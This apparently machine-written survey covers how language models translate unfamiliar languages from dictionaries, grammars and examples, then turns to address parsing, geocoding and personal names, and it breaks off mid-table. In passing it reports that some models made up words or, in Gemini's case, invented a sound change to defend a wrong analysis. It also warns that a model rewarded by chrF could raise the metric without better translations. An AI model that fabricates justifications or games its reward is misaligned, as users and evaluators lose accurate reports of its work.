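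Retrieved pairs gave the best result in the table for translation into Kalamang, though they were less than a hundredth as long as the book. For each word of the request, the program looked for five pairs containing a similar word. Most of the book is irrelevant to any one sentence, and the extra text may make the useful parts harder for the model to find.

The researchers found a similar pattern in Nepali and Guarani, which Gemini had probably seen in training. Giving Gemini the whole grammar book lowered its score for translation into Guarani from 26.6 to 22.2, while giving it only the book's pairs lowered the score to 25.8. A small translation model that the researchers trained on the Kalamang pairs scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the book.

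Grammatical information was more useful in one test of grammar, where Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with some words out of order. Adding a catalog of grammatical features, such as word order, to the translated sentence pairs improved accuracy by up to three percentage points, but the catalog was about 68,000 words long, more than two thirds the length of the whole grammar book. Linguists wrote the book for other linguists, so its style may be part of the difficulty. The translation results also come mainly from one fairly cheap model from 2024, so they are weak evidence about what stronger models can do with explanations.

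### Dictionaries and well-chosen examples

Manchu was an official language of China's Qing dynasty and is now critically endangered, but it has good dictionaries and grammars. Pei and colleagues used them to measure how much each kind of material helps with translation. They had GPT-4o translate 337 Manchu sentences into English, adding one component to the prompt at a time. Their measures included similarity of meaning, computed with a separate model that turns each sentence into a vector.

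| Material in the prompt | chrF | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The Manchu sentence only | 21.9 | 34.2 |
| + dictionary entries, suffixes and common phrases | 32.7 | 61.1 |
| + 10 random sentence pairs | 32.9 | 60.9 |
| + 10 similar sentence pairs instead | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| + grammar excerpts with examples | 33.8 | 60.4 |
| + instructions to analyze the sentence in steps | 33.4 | 59.0 |

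The dictionary accounted for almost all the improvement. Similar sentence pairs helped a little, and random pairs hardly at all. The grammar excerpts made no clear difference, even though a program had selected the ones relevant to each sentence.

The grammar book might, however, have shown a larger benefit if it had been tested before the dictionary, which already explained Manchu's suffixes. Manchu expresses so much through suffixes that a list of them is partly a grammar. For example, the word *tere* can mean "that", or it can be *te* ("sit") with a suffix that makes it "sitting". The prompt included both analyses, and the model had to choose between them from context.

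GPT-4o had probably seen some Manchu in training. To check how much this mattered, the researchers replaced every Manchu letter with another in the text, dictionary and examples, turning *amban* into *encep*. Scores fell only slightly for most models, so the models were relying mainly on the prompt. Larger models also used the prompt better. Within the Llama 3 family, the chrF score rose from 10.0 with 1 billion parameters to 31.0 with 70 billion.

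Retrieval works best when it covers every part of the sentence. Frontull and Ströhle (2025), in *Compensating for Data with Reasoning*, tested this on Ladin, a language of northern Italy with several written varieties. Their program takes up to seven consecutive words from a request and looks for translated sentences that contain that exact sequence. If it finds none, it tries shorter sequences, down to single words. It puts up to six examples of each sequence in the prompt.

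BLEU measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. For translation from Italian into the Val Badia variety of Ladin, the method raised DeepSeek-R1's BLEU score from 6.3 to 14.2, while random examples raised it only to 6.9. The older GPT-3.5 gained much less, from 4.9 to 7.3. For translation from Ladin into Italian, DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.5 with or without the examples. A model can often guess what a Ladin sentence means because Ladin closely resembles Italian, but it can't guess the exact spelling of a Ladin word it has never seen.

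The method can connect two varieties that have no translated text in common. One example in the prompt paired *suvënz*, from the Gherdëina variety, with the Italian *spesso* ("often"). Another paired *spesso* with *gonot* in Val Badia Ladin. DeepSeek-R1 combined the two examples and translated *suvënz* as *gonot*. This requires matching two words and copying a third, but it doesn't require a grammar rule.

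### Whether models can apply grammar rules

The Kalamang and Manchu studies left open whether a model could translate from rules alone. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) tested this directly in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*. A synchronous grammar is a set of rules that builds sentences in two languages at the same time. One rule in their example, which covers a fragment of English and Japanese, is:

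VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩

The left half of the rule builds an English verb phrase from a verb followed by a noun phrase, as in "open the box". The right half puts them in the opposite order, giving *hako wo akemasu*, literally "box open". Other rules pair individual words.

For the experiments, a program generated grammars with random vocabularies, so the models could not have seen the languages before. Each prompt contained a full grammar and one sentence to translate, but no example translations. Because the grammar also generates the correct translation, the researchers could score answers by exact match. The table shows results for sentences whose verb had to move to the end.

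| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5, exact match | GPT-5, chrF++ | GPT-5-mini, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 96.7% | 99.8 | 97.5% |
| 837 | 91.2% | 99.2 | 57.5% |
| 4,037 | 75.0% | 97.0 | 8.3% |
| 6,037 | 68.8% | 95.2 | 2.9% |
| 8,037 | 48.7% | 90.9 | 1.3% |

With the largest grammar, GPT-5 got more than half the sentences wrong but still scored above 90 on chrF++, so chrF++ alone would not have shown most of the decline.

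Petty and colleagues present their results as evidence against the conclusion of the Kalamang study, but the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Most of the 8,000 rules paired two words, as a dictionary entry does. Some of GPT-5's success was therefore dictionary lookup, which earlier models could also do.

The experiments on word order separate lookup from grammar more clearly. With 46 rules, the small model GPT-5-nano translated 89.2% of sentences correctly when both languages had the same order, but only 12.1% when the verb had to move to the end. It still had all the right words 80.4% of the time, so it could use the dictionary but usually failed to apply the rule. GPT-5 translated 96.3% of the sentences with a moved verb correctly. Its accuracy was about the same for all the word orders tested, including an object-first order that is very rare among real languages.

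GPT-5's accuracy, averaged over the different grammar sizes, fell from 95% on sentences of about five words to 73% on the longest ones.

Subject-verb agreement caused a larger drop. In the invented language from earlier, *kema* becomes *kemen* when the subject is plural, and Petty and colleagues gave some of their languages similar endings. With 25 rules, GPT-5 scored 99.6% when neither language had agreement, but between 40% and 45% when at least one did. With 10,000 rules, it scored 73% without agreement and between 25% and 36% with it.

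I'd be cautious about those results if only because of one odd pattern.

GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 had identical scores on grammars of up to 1,000 rules when only the source language had grammatical agreement. Models of different strength rarely fail equally often by chance, so ambiguous forms or the scoring may explain part of the drop in scores.

Accuracy also varied by script. With 4,026 rules, GPT-5 scored 55% when the target language used Latin letters, 44% with Cyrillic and 38% with Hebrew. When the Hebrew text included vowel marks, accuracy was zero at every grammar size. Computers store these marks as separate characters, and two strings that look identical can contain them in different orders, so encoding may explain some of the failures. The lower score for Hebrew without vowel marks is harder to explain by encoding. Models seem to have more trouble copying letter sequences that are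 unlike their training data, even when the correct word is in the prompt.

GPT-5's most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, leaving a word untranslated and omitting a word. These are mostly lookup errors, so retrieving only the entries needed for each sentence might prevent many of them. The experiments did not test this, because every prompt contained the whole grammar.

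### Vocabulary that resembles known languages

A dictionary should help most when a model can't guess the words. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConlangBench* with 21 constructed (deliberately invented) languages. Some, such as Interlingua, take their vocabulary from natural languages, so an English speaker can recognize words like *human* and *dignitate*. Others, such as Kotava and Klingon, have words that resemble no natural language.

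Without a dictionary, ten models with downloadable weights averaged 35.2 chrF++ when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 from languages with invented vocabulary. The researchers then gave two models the dictionary entry whose spelling was closest to each word in the sentence.

| Model | Gain with invented vocabulary | Gain with borrowed vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
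| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The difference is consistent with models already recognizing many of the borrowed words. Languages with invented vocabulary also had more room to improve because they started from lower scores. Borrowing helps only if the words remain recognizable. Volapük, a nineteenth-century language whose name comes from the English words "world" and "speak", changed its borrowed words so much that models scored far lower on it than on most similar languages.

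A dictionary can list a word's possible meanings, but the model still has to choose one from context. This matters in Toki Pona, which has only about 130 words, so each one covers many meanings. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 52.1 when translating into Toki Pona but only 34.5 when translating out of it, the reverse of the usual pattern.

### Training a model to use reference material

Developers can also train a model to make better use of the material it later receives. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*. Both methods used prompts with dictionary entries, three or five sentence pairs and, where available, two grammar passages. The training languages included four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven other languages with little text.

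Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the reference translation token by token. In the reinforcement-learning version, the model writes several translations for each prompt, and each one's chrF score serves as its reward rᵢ. The program compares that reward with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

If three translations score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their values of A are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. Training makes the choices behind the best translation more likely and those behind the worst less likely. The model writes out its reasoning before translating, but only the final translation affects the reward.

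The table shows chrF on a scale from 0 to 1 for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. The unseen languages are Kalamang, Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin. This training included none of them, although the original model's training data may have included some.

| Training | Romansh varieties in the training data | Other Romansh varieties | Five unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
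| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.27 |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best on the training languages and their close relatives, but it halved the average score on unseen languages. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on Kalamang (0.29 against 0.26) but 0.06 or less on each of the other four. Reinforcement learning improved the scores on all five. A smaller Llama model showed the same overall pattern.

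Removing the reference material helps explain the difference. Without it, the supervised model still scored 0.46 on the Romansh varieties used in training, so it had stored much of what it needed in its weights. The reinforcement-learning model fell to 0.30 on those varieties, and its average on the unseen languages dropped from 0.27 to 0.12. This suggests that the reinforcement-learning model had learned to use the prompt more than it had learned the languages.

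The dictionary and the sentence pairs were again the most useful materials. For English to Kalamang, training and testing without the dictionary lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.26. Leaving out the sentence pairs lowered it to 0.27, and leaving out the grammar passages lowered it only to 0.33.

One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." The supervised model wrote that Rustam wants to wash his hands. The reinforcement-learning model wrote "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold", which is much closer. Šnajdr and colleagues used chrF as both the reward and the test score, without human ratings. The model could have learned to raise chrF without improving the translation, so its real advantage may be smaller than the scores indicate.

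Speech recognition can use examples in a similar way. In November 2025 Meta released Omnilingual ASR, a speech-recognition system for more than 1,600 languages. Given a few recordings with their transcripts, one version can transcribe a new recording in the same language without further training. Speakers of an unsupported language can therefore supply their own examples, although the results are less accurate than for languages the system has trained on. Transcription is easier than translation in one respect, because the system has to learn how a language spells its sounds but not what its words mean.

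### The 2026 linguistics olympiad

Contestants at the International Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, work out the rules of unfamiliar languages from a small set of examples. They get no grammar book, so the problems test whether someone can discover rules as well as apply them. For *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave language models the 2026 individual problems while the problems were still unpublished. Members of the official jury graded the answers and explanations from five systems much as they grade students' work.

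The automatic score in the table is the geometric mean of chrF and exact match, √(chrF × exact match). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a chrF of 82.9 and an exact-match score of 68.1, which gives 75.1.

| System | Jury score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| Top entry in the open competition | 5.9 | 19.8 |
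| Eleventh entry in the open competition | 2.5 | 14.6 |

The lowest gold-medal score was 70.0 and the lowest silver was 58.4. Claude would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. The mid-size open models fell well short of the 35.3 needed for an honorable mention, even though the researchers used the answer key to pick the best of the four answers for each task. The jury didn't grade the largest open models, but their automatic scores were closer to the leaders'. Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored 45.2, compared with 52.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

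The automatic chrF scores ranked the five systems in the same order as the jury did, but were about 13 points higher than the jury's scores for the three weakest systems. chrF gives partial credit for fragments of a wrong answer, including words copied from the question. For the two strongest systems, the chrF scores were about four points lower than the jury's, partly because the jury also rewarded correct explanations.

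Entries in the open competition had to run on one modest graphics card within 30 minutes, so most of the best ones used a 14-billion-parameter model. Small changes in how teams ran the model made a large difference. The leading teams turned off a setting that discourages repetition, because many words in these languages repeat characters. Asking the model for step-by-step reasoning lowered a team's automatic score by 1.6 points on average, and requiring answers in JSON, a common data format, lowered it by 4.7. An address parser built on a small model might also be less accurate when it has to answer in JSON.

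The models might have recognized the languages instead of solving the problems, so Sánchez and colleagues removed the language names and background information and retested seven models. The changes in the models' average scores ranged from −11.7 to +7.4 points, and none was statistically significant. Claude's score fell from 60.1 to 57.2. The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but the models didn't depend on the names.

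Yélî Dnye, spoken in Papua New Guinea, was the only language with a significant drop (5.8 points). Its name was a clue, because *dnye* means "language" and one question asked for the meaning of *nkéli dnye*, "English language".

Writing an unfamiliar language was again harder than reading it. The top ten competition entries did best at translating into English from Komnzo, another language of Papua New Guinea, but none produced an exact translation into Komnzo.

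The jury mainly criticized the models for often explaining one task at a time instead of finding a compact set of rules for the whole problem. Gemini gave a wrong account of how Yélî Dnye forms certain words, then gave the right one when asked about it directly in a later question. The researchers had asked for a separate explanation for each task, which probably made such contradictions more likely.

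The strongest models also missed some broad patterns. None of them identified the *-a-* that marks the more distant past in Komnzo verbs. This is like memorizing *dusen*, from the earlier invented language, as a separate word without noticing that *-en* marks a plural subject. Gemini invented a sound change to defend a wrong analysis of another verb. Weaker models made up words and sounds that weren't in the problems, or hedged rules that had no exceptions. The jury found that the models were wordier than the students and used technical terms such as "iambic feet" without giving a complete analysis.

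## Parsing addresses in unfamiliar formats

Software handles an address in up to three ways. Normalizing rewrites different versions of an address in one standard form, so that "30 W 26th St" matches "Thirty West Twenty-Sixth Street". Parsing splits an address into labeled fields. Geocoding, done by a system called a geocoder, turns an address into map coordinates.

Even normalizing an address depends on knowing the language. In English "St." can mean "Street" or "Saint", while in German it can mean "Sankt". Al Barrentine, who created the widely used open-source parser and normalizer libpostal, explains in *Inside Libpostal* that the program returns every expansion it finds, including nonsense such as "Main Saint". Other software can then treat two addresses as a match if they share an expansion.

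CDQ's *Japan Address Standard* describes the nested areas of a Japanese address, which don't match Western address fields well. The company Precisely, which sells address-matching software, uses a separate level for each area. The table shows those levels for the Tokyo address, with the nearest label in libpostal and in Deepparse, a newer parser.

| Part | Level | Nearest libpostal label | Nearest Deepparse tag |
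|---|---|---|---|
| 東京都 | Prefecture | state | Province |
| 渋谷区 | Ward | city | Municipality |
| 渋谷 | Town area | city_district | none |
| 2丁目 | Chōme | none | none |
| 21 | Block | house_number | none |
| 1 | Building | house_number | StreetNumber |

libpostal deliberately labels Japanese block numbers as house numbers, to keep its list of labels short. A parser can therefore do exactly what its developers intended and still lose the difference between a block and a building.

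### Rules for one country

The simplest parser for Japanese addresses looks for the characters that end the names of prefectures and municipalities. Prefecture names end in 都, 道, 府 or 県, and most municipality names end in 市, 区, 町 or 村. Cutting after the first character of each kind splits the Tokyo address 東京都渋谷区渋谷2丁目21-1 into 東京都, 渋谷区 and 渋谷2丁目21-1. Another rule can then take the text before the first digit as the town area, the number before 丁目 as the chōme, and the last two numbers as the block and building.

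Nominatim, the main search engine for the volunteer-edited map OpenStreetMap, uses rules like the first two. *GSoC'23* (miku0, 2023) describes adding them during a summer programming project. The time for 1,000 searches fell from 2,260 to 1,679 seconds, and the average number of database queries per address fell from 14.8 to 4.9. However, the share of searches with no result rose from 2.3% to 3.2%. Splitting the text beforehand with a Japanese dictionary program reduced that share to 0.3%, but the searches took 2,402 seconds.

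The ending characters also occur inside names. The city of Fuchū (府中市) begins with 府, so if a customer left out the prefecture, a simple rule would cut the name after its first character. Nominatim reduces this risk by treating these cuts as weaker evidence of a boundary than a comma.

### How libpostal labels each word

Writing rules for every country would take a huge amount of work, so libpostal learns from examples. Contributors to OpenStreetMap enter the house number, street and other parts of an address in separate fields. Barrentine's program arranged these fields in each country's usual order to produce addresses with a known label for every word. It also removed parts of addresses at random so that the parser would learn to handle short inputs such as "Berlin, DE".

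The parser scores each possible label using features of the word and its surroundings. These include the neighboring words, the labels of earlier words, and whether a phrase appears in a list of place names. It also replaces every digit with D, so all five-digit numbers become DDDDD and the parser can recognize a ZIP code it has never seen. When the parser guesses wrong during training, it adds 1 to each active feature's weight for the correct label and subtracts 1 from that feature's weight for the guessed label.

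The first version chose labels one word at a time. Barrentine, in *Statistical NLP on OpenStreetMap, Part 2*, describes a later version that uses a conditional random field, a model that picks the best sequence of labels for the whole address. In simplified form, it looks for the labels y that maximize:

score(y) = Σₜ [s(xₜ, yₜ) + b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

Here s measures how well a label fits a word, and b measures how well that label follows the previous one. Suppose "Brooklyn" scores 3 as a city and 2 as a road, "Avenue" scores 0 as a city and 4 as a road, and repeating a label adds 2. A parser that works from left to right labels "Brooklyn" a city and "Avenue" a road, which totals 7. Labeling both words as a road totals 8, so the new model gets "Brooklyn Avenue" right.

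Barrentine trained this version on over a billion examples. It labeled every word correctly in 99.45% of the addresses he had held back for testing, up from 98.9% for the first version. But the test addresses came from the same sources as the training data, so this result is weak evidence of how well it parses unfamiliar formats.

A parser can misread an address even when that address was in its training data. A user in Japan reported that libpostal misread 茨城県取手市井野台, which is in Toride City (取手市), Ibaraki Prefecture (茨城県). The parser returned 茨城県取手 as the state and 市, the character for "city", as the city. It got the address right when the user reversed the order of the parts. The original address was in the training file, but the project's maintainer suspected that the training examples sometimes left out characters such as 市.

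One report isn't enough to establish how often this happens. Seven of the nine characters had the right label but two of the three fields were wrong, so the result looks very different depending on whether you count characters or fields. On the Tokyo address, the same mistake would give a state called 東京都渋谷 and a city called 区.

### What a neural parser learned about order

Deepparse parses addresses without hand-built lists of places or abbreviations. It first computes a vector for each word from the word's pieces. An encoder processes these vectors in order and compresses the whole address into a single vector. A decoder then uses that vector to assign each word one of eight tags. In some versions, the decoder can also use information about individual words.

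In *Multinational Address Parsing*, Yassine, Beauchemin and colleagues (2021) trained six versions of this design on addresses from 20 countries. The versions averaged between 99.6% and 99.7% of tags correct on new addresses from those countries, a more forgiving measure than Barrentine's. The researchers then tested them on addresses from 41 other countries without further training.

| Country absent from training | Correct tags, lowest to highest version |
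|---|---|
| New Caledonia | 99.3–99.5% |
| New Zealand | 93.6–99.4% |
| India | 69.1–81.1% |
| Greece | 41.0–85.0% |
| Japan | 35.3–43.9% |
| Hungary | 23.5–48.9% |

New Caledonian addresses were easy to parse because they are in French and look like addresses from France, which were in the training data. Hungary's low scores may be due to its address order, which puts the city before the street. South Korea was the only training country where larger areas came first. An unfamiliar script can't explain Hungary's scores, because its addresses use the Latin alphabet.

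The models had scored almost 100% on Korean addresses. To check whether they had memorized the Korean order, Yassine and colleagues rearranged 6,000 of these addresses to follow two orders common in other countries in the training data. Accuracy fell to 28%, while random tagging would score 12%. The training data had included both the Korean words and the new orders, but never together. The models had apparently learned a fixed order for Korean text and could make only limited use of the words.

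The models also parsed incomplete addresses less accurately, averaging between 61% and 68% on addresses from the training countries that lacked a street, city, province or postal code. Adding 50,000 incomplete addresses per country to the training data raised the best model's accuracy to 98%. Discouraging the encoder from recording an address's country did not reliably improve parsing for countries absent from the training data.

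### Better models and messier addresses

These results date from 2021, and the models were small even then. *Deepparse* (Beauchemin and Yassine, 2023) is a later version that users can retrain with new countries and tags. With enough labeled Japanese addresses, the company could add a chōme tag. The main drawback is speed, since Deepparse took at least 65 times as long per address as libpostal on an ordinary processor.

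Later work also tested parsers on text that people had typed. *Fighting crime with Transformers* (Hammami, Baligand and Petrovski, 2024) studied bank payment messages, which can contain names, phone numbers or notes such as "Address information is in line 4". libpostal had an F1 score of 0.99 on clean addresses but only 0.68 on 1,600 real messages. A large version of XLM-R trained for the task scored 0.80 on the same messages.

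Hammami and colleagues trained their models on clean addresses rearranged to match the order of real messages. A smaller model's score on countries it had not trained on then rose from 0.89 to 0.92, but the test addresses had also changed. The researchers warn that the rearranged training data may have included the orders used in the test countries. A company that wants to cover more countries therefore has a good reason to vary the order during training. All the messages were in Latin letters, so the results don't show how well this would work on the original Tokyo address.

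Banks will still need such parsers for a while. Swift, which runs the main network for international payment messages, had planned to stop accepting fully free-text addresses in November 2026. In August it postponed the change because institutions in all regions had been unable to meet the requirement, according to The Paypers' *Swift extends ISO 20022 structured address deadline*.

### A pipeline built around a language model

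A general language model can parse addresses from instructions alone. *Toward building next-generation Geocoding systems* (2025), a review of the field, describes a 2023 test of ChatGPT on 230,000 US addresses containing various errors. Its results were promising compared with those of older neural parsers, though it was limited to three labels.

In *A System for Name and Address Parsing with Large Language Models*, Tarannum, Mohammed and colleagues (2026) describe a more complete system, which they built with Claude Sonnet 4. It works in four steps and fills 17 fields. Seven fields hold a record number, a person's name and the country, and the other ten hold the rest of the address.

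A program normalizes an address by cleaning up spacing, expanding abbreviations and converting characters to standard forms. For example, it would convert the full-width digits ２１ in a Japanese address to 21.

The prompt gives the model the field names in a fixed order, a few rules and worked examples. Under the rules, the model must not invent data and must leave unknown fields empty.

To constrain the output, the system has the model write one line per record, with a vertical bar between fields. It rejects any line with the wrong number of fields and retries once. It also uses a low temperature. The model divides its raw token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low value makes the most likely tokens even more likely.

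The researchers set the temperature to 0.3 and describe the system as completely reproducible, but this setting still leaves some randomness. If the top two tokens' raw scores differ by 0.5 and no other token is likely, the model picks the lower-scoring one about 16% of the time.

The system validates an address by using fixed rules to check the fields and compare them with each other. For example, it flags a record that pairs the ZIP code 02139 with California, because that ZIP code belongs to Massachusetts. It also sends a person any record that has a house number but no street name.

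Stricter systems constrain the model while it writes by setting the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scaling up the rest. This guarantees a valid format but can force a false answer. For example, a model might give 東京都 almost all the probability for the state field, with 0.1% for TX and 0.05% for TN. If the system allows only TX and TN, the probability of TX rises to 67%. The list of allowed answers therefore needs an empty value.

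Asking for a valid format in the prompt can also make the content less accurate. *LLMStructBench* (2026) compared five prompting strategies on 22 models. The right strategy helped weaker models produce valid structures but increased the number of errors in the content.

### Testing the 99.8% result

Tarannum and colleagues report that 99.8% of rows were exactly right, but several of their other figures don't fit this one. They compare it with 99.34% for an older system and describe the improvement as a 23% reduction in errors. The error rate fell from 0.66% to 0.2%, which is a reduction of about 70%:

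(0.66 − 0.20) / 0.66 ≈ 0.70

A row is correct only if every field is correct. Street names and postal codes were right 99.7% of the time and apartment numbers 99.3%, so no more than 99.3% of rows can be correct. The paper also groups records by the system's confidence, and the accuracies of those groups average 99.1%, which would mean about nine errors per 1,000 records instead of two.

The researchers tested the system on only 1,000 held-out records, so an error rate of 0.2% means two wrong rows. Yet they divide the errors into three types, with shares of 45%, 35% and 20%, which would normally require about 20 errors. Even if there were only two, a sample this small can't rule out a true error rate of 0.7%, slightly worse than the older system's.

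The data also provide little evidence about unfamiliar formats. Only 300 of the 1,500 records in the full collection were international. The rest were 500 synthetic records, 400 standard US addresses and 300 addresses from Puerto Rico, which uses US ZIP codes.

The schema is a bigger problem because it requires a two-letter US state code and a ZIP code of five or nine digits, while Japanese postal codes have seven. A correct parse of the Tokyo address would have a building number but no street name, so the system would send it to a person. A parse that incorrectly called Shibuya a street and left the state and postal code empty might pass every check.

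The four-step design is still sensible, and a company could write Japanese fields and rules for it without retraining the model. But the 99.8% figure shouldn't be used to predict how well that would work.

### From a parsed address to a place on the map

In *MESSY STREETS*, Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026) tested 12 geocoders on addresses copied exactly from web pages. They started with 95 million addresses that websites had marked up for search engines. Removing duplicates and records without coordinates left almost 17 million. For their main test set of 10,000, they kept only addresses whose street appeared near the right location in one of two open databases. A language model then checked each match and rejected addresses with an unusable street, postal code or country.

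Each geocoder received the same 1,000 addresses from this set. An answer counted as correct if it fell in the same map cell as the true location, and the smallest cells measured about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometers. The last column below shows the share of returned answers that were correct.

| Geocoder | Returned a result | Correct cell | Correct when it returned a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Maps | 100.0% | 88.3% | 88% |
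| TomTom | 94.0% | 79.4% | 84% |
| OpenCage | 98.4% | 68.2% | 69% |
| Pelias (open source) | 96.6% | 67.8% | 70% |
| Photon (open source) | 88.1% | 62.8% | 71% |
| Nominatim (open source) | 68.2% | 55.6% | 82% |

Gaere and von Wangenheim conclude that the open-source geocoders fall behind mainly because they return fewer results. That is true of Nominatim, which was nearly as accurate as Google when it returned a result, although it may have answered only the easier queries. But Pelias almost always returned a result, and 30% of its results were in the wrong cell.

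Nominatim returns nothing if it fails to recognize even one part of a query. One British address failed because it ended in "Großbritannien", the German name for Great Britain, and an American one failed because its street name was in Chinese. Longer addresses are more likely to fail because they have more parts to recognize. If Nominatim had a 97% chance of recognizing each of ten parts, independently of the others, it would recognize all ten only 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰).

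The researchers examined 20 failed addresses and found that Nominatim could locate every one after they corrected the text by hand. Some corrections only removed details that a geocoder doesn't need, such as a suite number or a repeated city. A parser could make many of these corrections automatically by sending only the useful fields, but the researchers did not test this.

The address company can learn little about Japan from these results. Only 4% of the addresses were from Asia, and 98% were in Latin letters. Each address also had to match a known street, which probably excluded most ordinary Japanese addresses.

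### Adapting to a single address

A company can combine these tools and choose among them for each address. For the romanized version, 2-21-1 Shibuya, Shibuya-ku, Tokyo, it would first work out the country. The customer may have selected Japan as the delivery country, and the ending "-ku" is another clue.

When the evidence is mixed, a system can consider more than one possibility. libpostal does this with languages when it normalizes an address. If its classifier assigns a 99% probability to one language, the program can use only that language's abbreviations. If it assigns 62% to French and 33% to Dutch, the program can use both languages' abbreviations.

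The system then chooses a format. It can send the address to a parser built for one country, such as the open-source japanese-address-parser, or give a language model a Japanese schema. It can also run several parsers and check their results against a gazetteer, a list of known places and the areas that contain them.

| | Western parse | Japanese parse |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | Region | Prefecture |
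| Shibuya-ku | City | Ward |
| Shibuya | Street | Town area |
| 2-21-1 | House number | Chōme 2, block 21, building 1 |
| Gazetteer check | No street called Shibuya in the ward | Town area and chōme both exist |

Choosing between these answers requires the probability of each country as well as each parser's confidence. Suppose the Western parser's confidence is 95% if the address is Western, and the Japanese parser's is 80% if it is Japanese. If the other evidence gives Japan a probability of 70%, the Japanese parse is more likely to be correct overall (0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, against 0.30 × 0.95 ≈ 0.29).

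The gazetteer check should cover which places contain which, as well as their names. In an address in Tokyo's Shibuya ward, a parser could wrongly find 京都 (Kyoto) inside 東京都 (Tokyo Metropolis). The check would catch this error because Shibuya isn't in Kyoto, even though both are real places. A failed check can also mean that the gazetteer is out of date, so it is a better reason to review an address than to reject it.

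An address can have more than one valid interpretation. Tokyo and Hiroshima Prefecture each have a city called Fuchū (府中市), so an address that omits the prefecture may fit both. The system should then ask the customer or look for a postal code. If it still can't tell which city is meant, it should abstain, using a confidence threshold based on the cost of a wrong delivery.

It can also leave just part of an address unparsed. *Structured addresses and ISO 20022* (Schuldt, 2026) describes a hybrid payment format that requires separate fields for the town and country but allows up to two lines of free text for the rest. The company could store Japan as the country and Shibuya-ku as the town, and leave "2-21-1 Shibuya" as the customer typed it. This record doesn't mislabel anything as a street, and a delivery driver in Tokyo could still use it.

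### Descriptions that aren't addresses

Some customers describe a place instead of giving its address, for example "200 meters south of the station". A gazetteer may contain the station but not the point the customer means. *ReaGeo* (2026) handles such descriptions with a three-billion-parameter language model that outputs the location directly, without first filling in address fields.

The model writes a geohash, a short code for a cell on the map. A program creates the code by alternately halving the ranges of longitude and latitude and recording which half contains the point. Shibuya is east of 0°, north of the equator, east of 90°, south of 45° and east of 135°. Writing 1 for the eastern or northern half and 0 for the other gives the binary number 11101, or 29, which the code represents as "x". Each further character narrows the area, and ReaGeo uses nine characters in total, for a precision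 of about 2.4 meters.

The researchers trained the model on place names, addresses and search queries from Beijing, along with descriptions of how nearby places relate to each other. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that rose as the answer got closer to the true point. To create vague queries, they added a random direction and a distance between 30 and 500 meters to each description.

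The table shows the results for urban Beijing. The last row gives the calculated result for a hypothetical system that locates every landmark perfectly but ignores the direction and distance.

| System | Ordinary queries, within 100 m | Vague queries, within 100 m | Vague queries, within 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaGeo | 81.9% | 41.5% | 71.5% |
| Baidu Maps | 66.4% | 22.1% | 42.2% |
| Tencent Maps | 69.9% | 11.8% | 31.2% |
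| Perfect landmark, offset ignored | 100% | 15% | 36% |

ReaGeo did far better on vague queries than the imaginary system that ignores directions, so it must have used them. Tencent's results look like those of a system that mostly ignored them. ReaGeo had trained only on north, south, east and west, but it could also use directions such as northeast. On a test that combined urban and rural areas, it placed 50.5% of queries with these new directions within 200 meters, compared with 61.1% of queries with the four directions in its training.

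None of the competing methods separated the landmark from the direction and distance and then calculated the location. A system that did this might perform well without a specially trained model. For an address 200 meters south of a station, it would use a geocoder to find the station, then subtract about 0.0018 degrees of latitude.

ReaGeo can also produce many candidate locations for one query. For a road, 50 candidates tended to spread out along its length. A company could treat a wide spread as a sign that a description is too vague for a delivery, although the researchers used it only to draw maps.

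ReaGeo's knowledge of places comes largely from its training data, which covered the area around every test location in Beijing. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the model's memory from its reasoning, and they expect a larger area to require a larger model. To use this approach for Tokyo, the company would probably have to train the model on Tokyo locations first.

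## Unfamiliar personal and place names in text and speech

Names are harder to learn from examples than address formats. A country has only a few address formats, but people keep creating names, so no training set can contain them all. Parents invent first names, developers name new streets, and people who move abroad respell their surnames in another alphabet.

Spelling is also a poor guide to what a name refers to. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Adomite, a real surname one letter away from the mineral adamite. Given a text saying that someone had found "traces of Adomite" at a work site, popular language models labeled Adomite a substance, although the next sentence referred to a culprit.

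渋谷 (Shibuya) is just as ambiguous, because it is a ward, a district and a surname. "The parcel is for Shibuya" probably refers to a person, and "the parcel is going to Shibuya" to a place. The internal features that separate known names from unknown ones don't help tell the two apart, since they are active on both people and cities.

### Names that don't fit first, middle and last

Suppose the company's form has fields for a first, middle and last name, and a program fills them by splitting the customer's full name at the spaces. The table shows what happens to three names discussed by the W3C, which sets standards for the web.

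| Full name | What the program stores | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Björk Guðmundsdóttir | First: Björk; last: Guðmundsdóttir | Given name Björk; patronymic "Guðmundur's daughter" |
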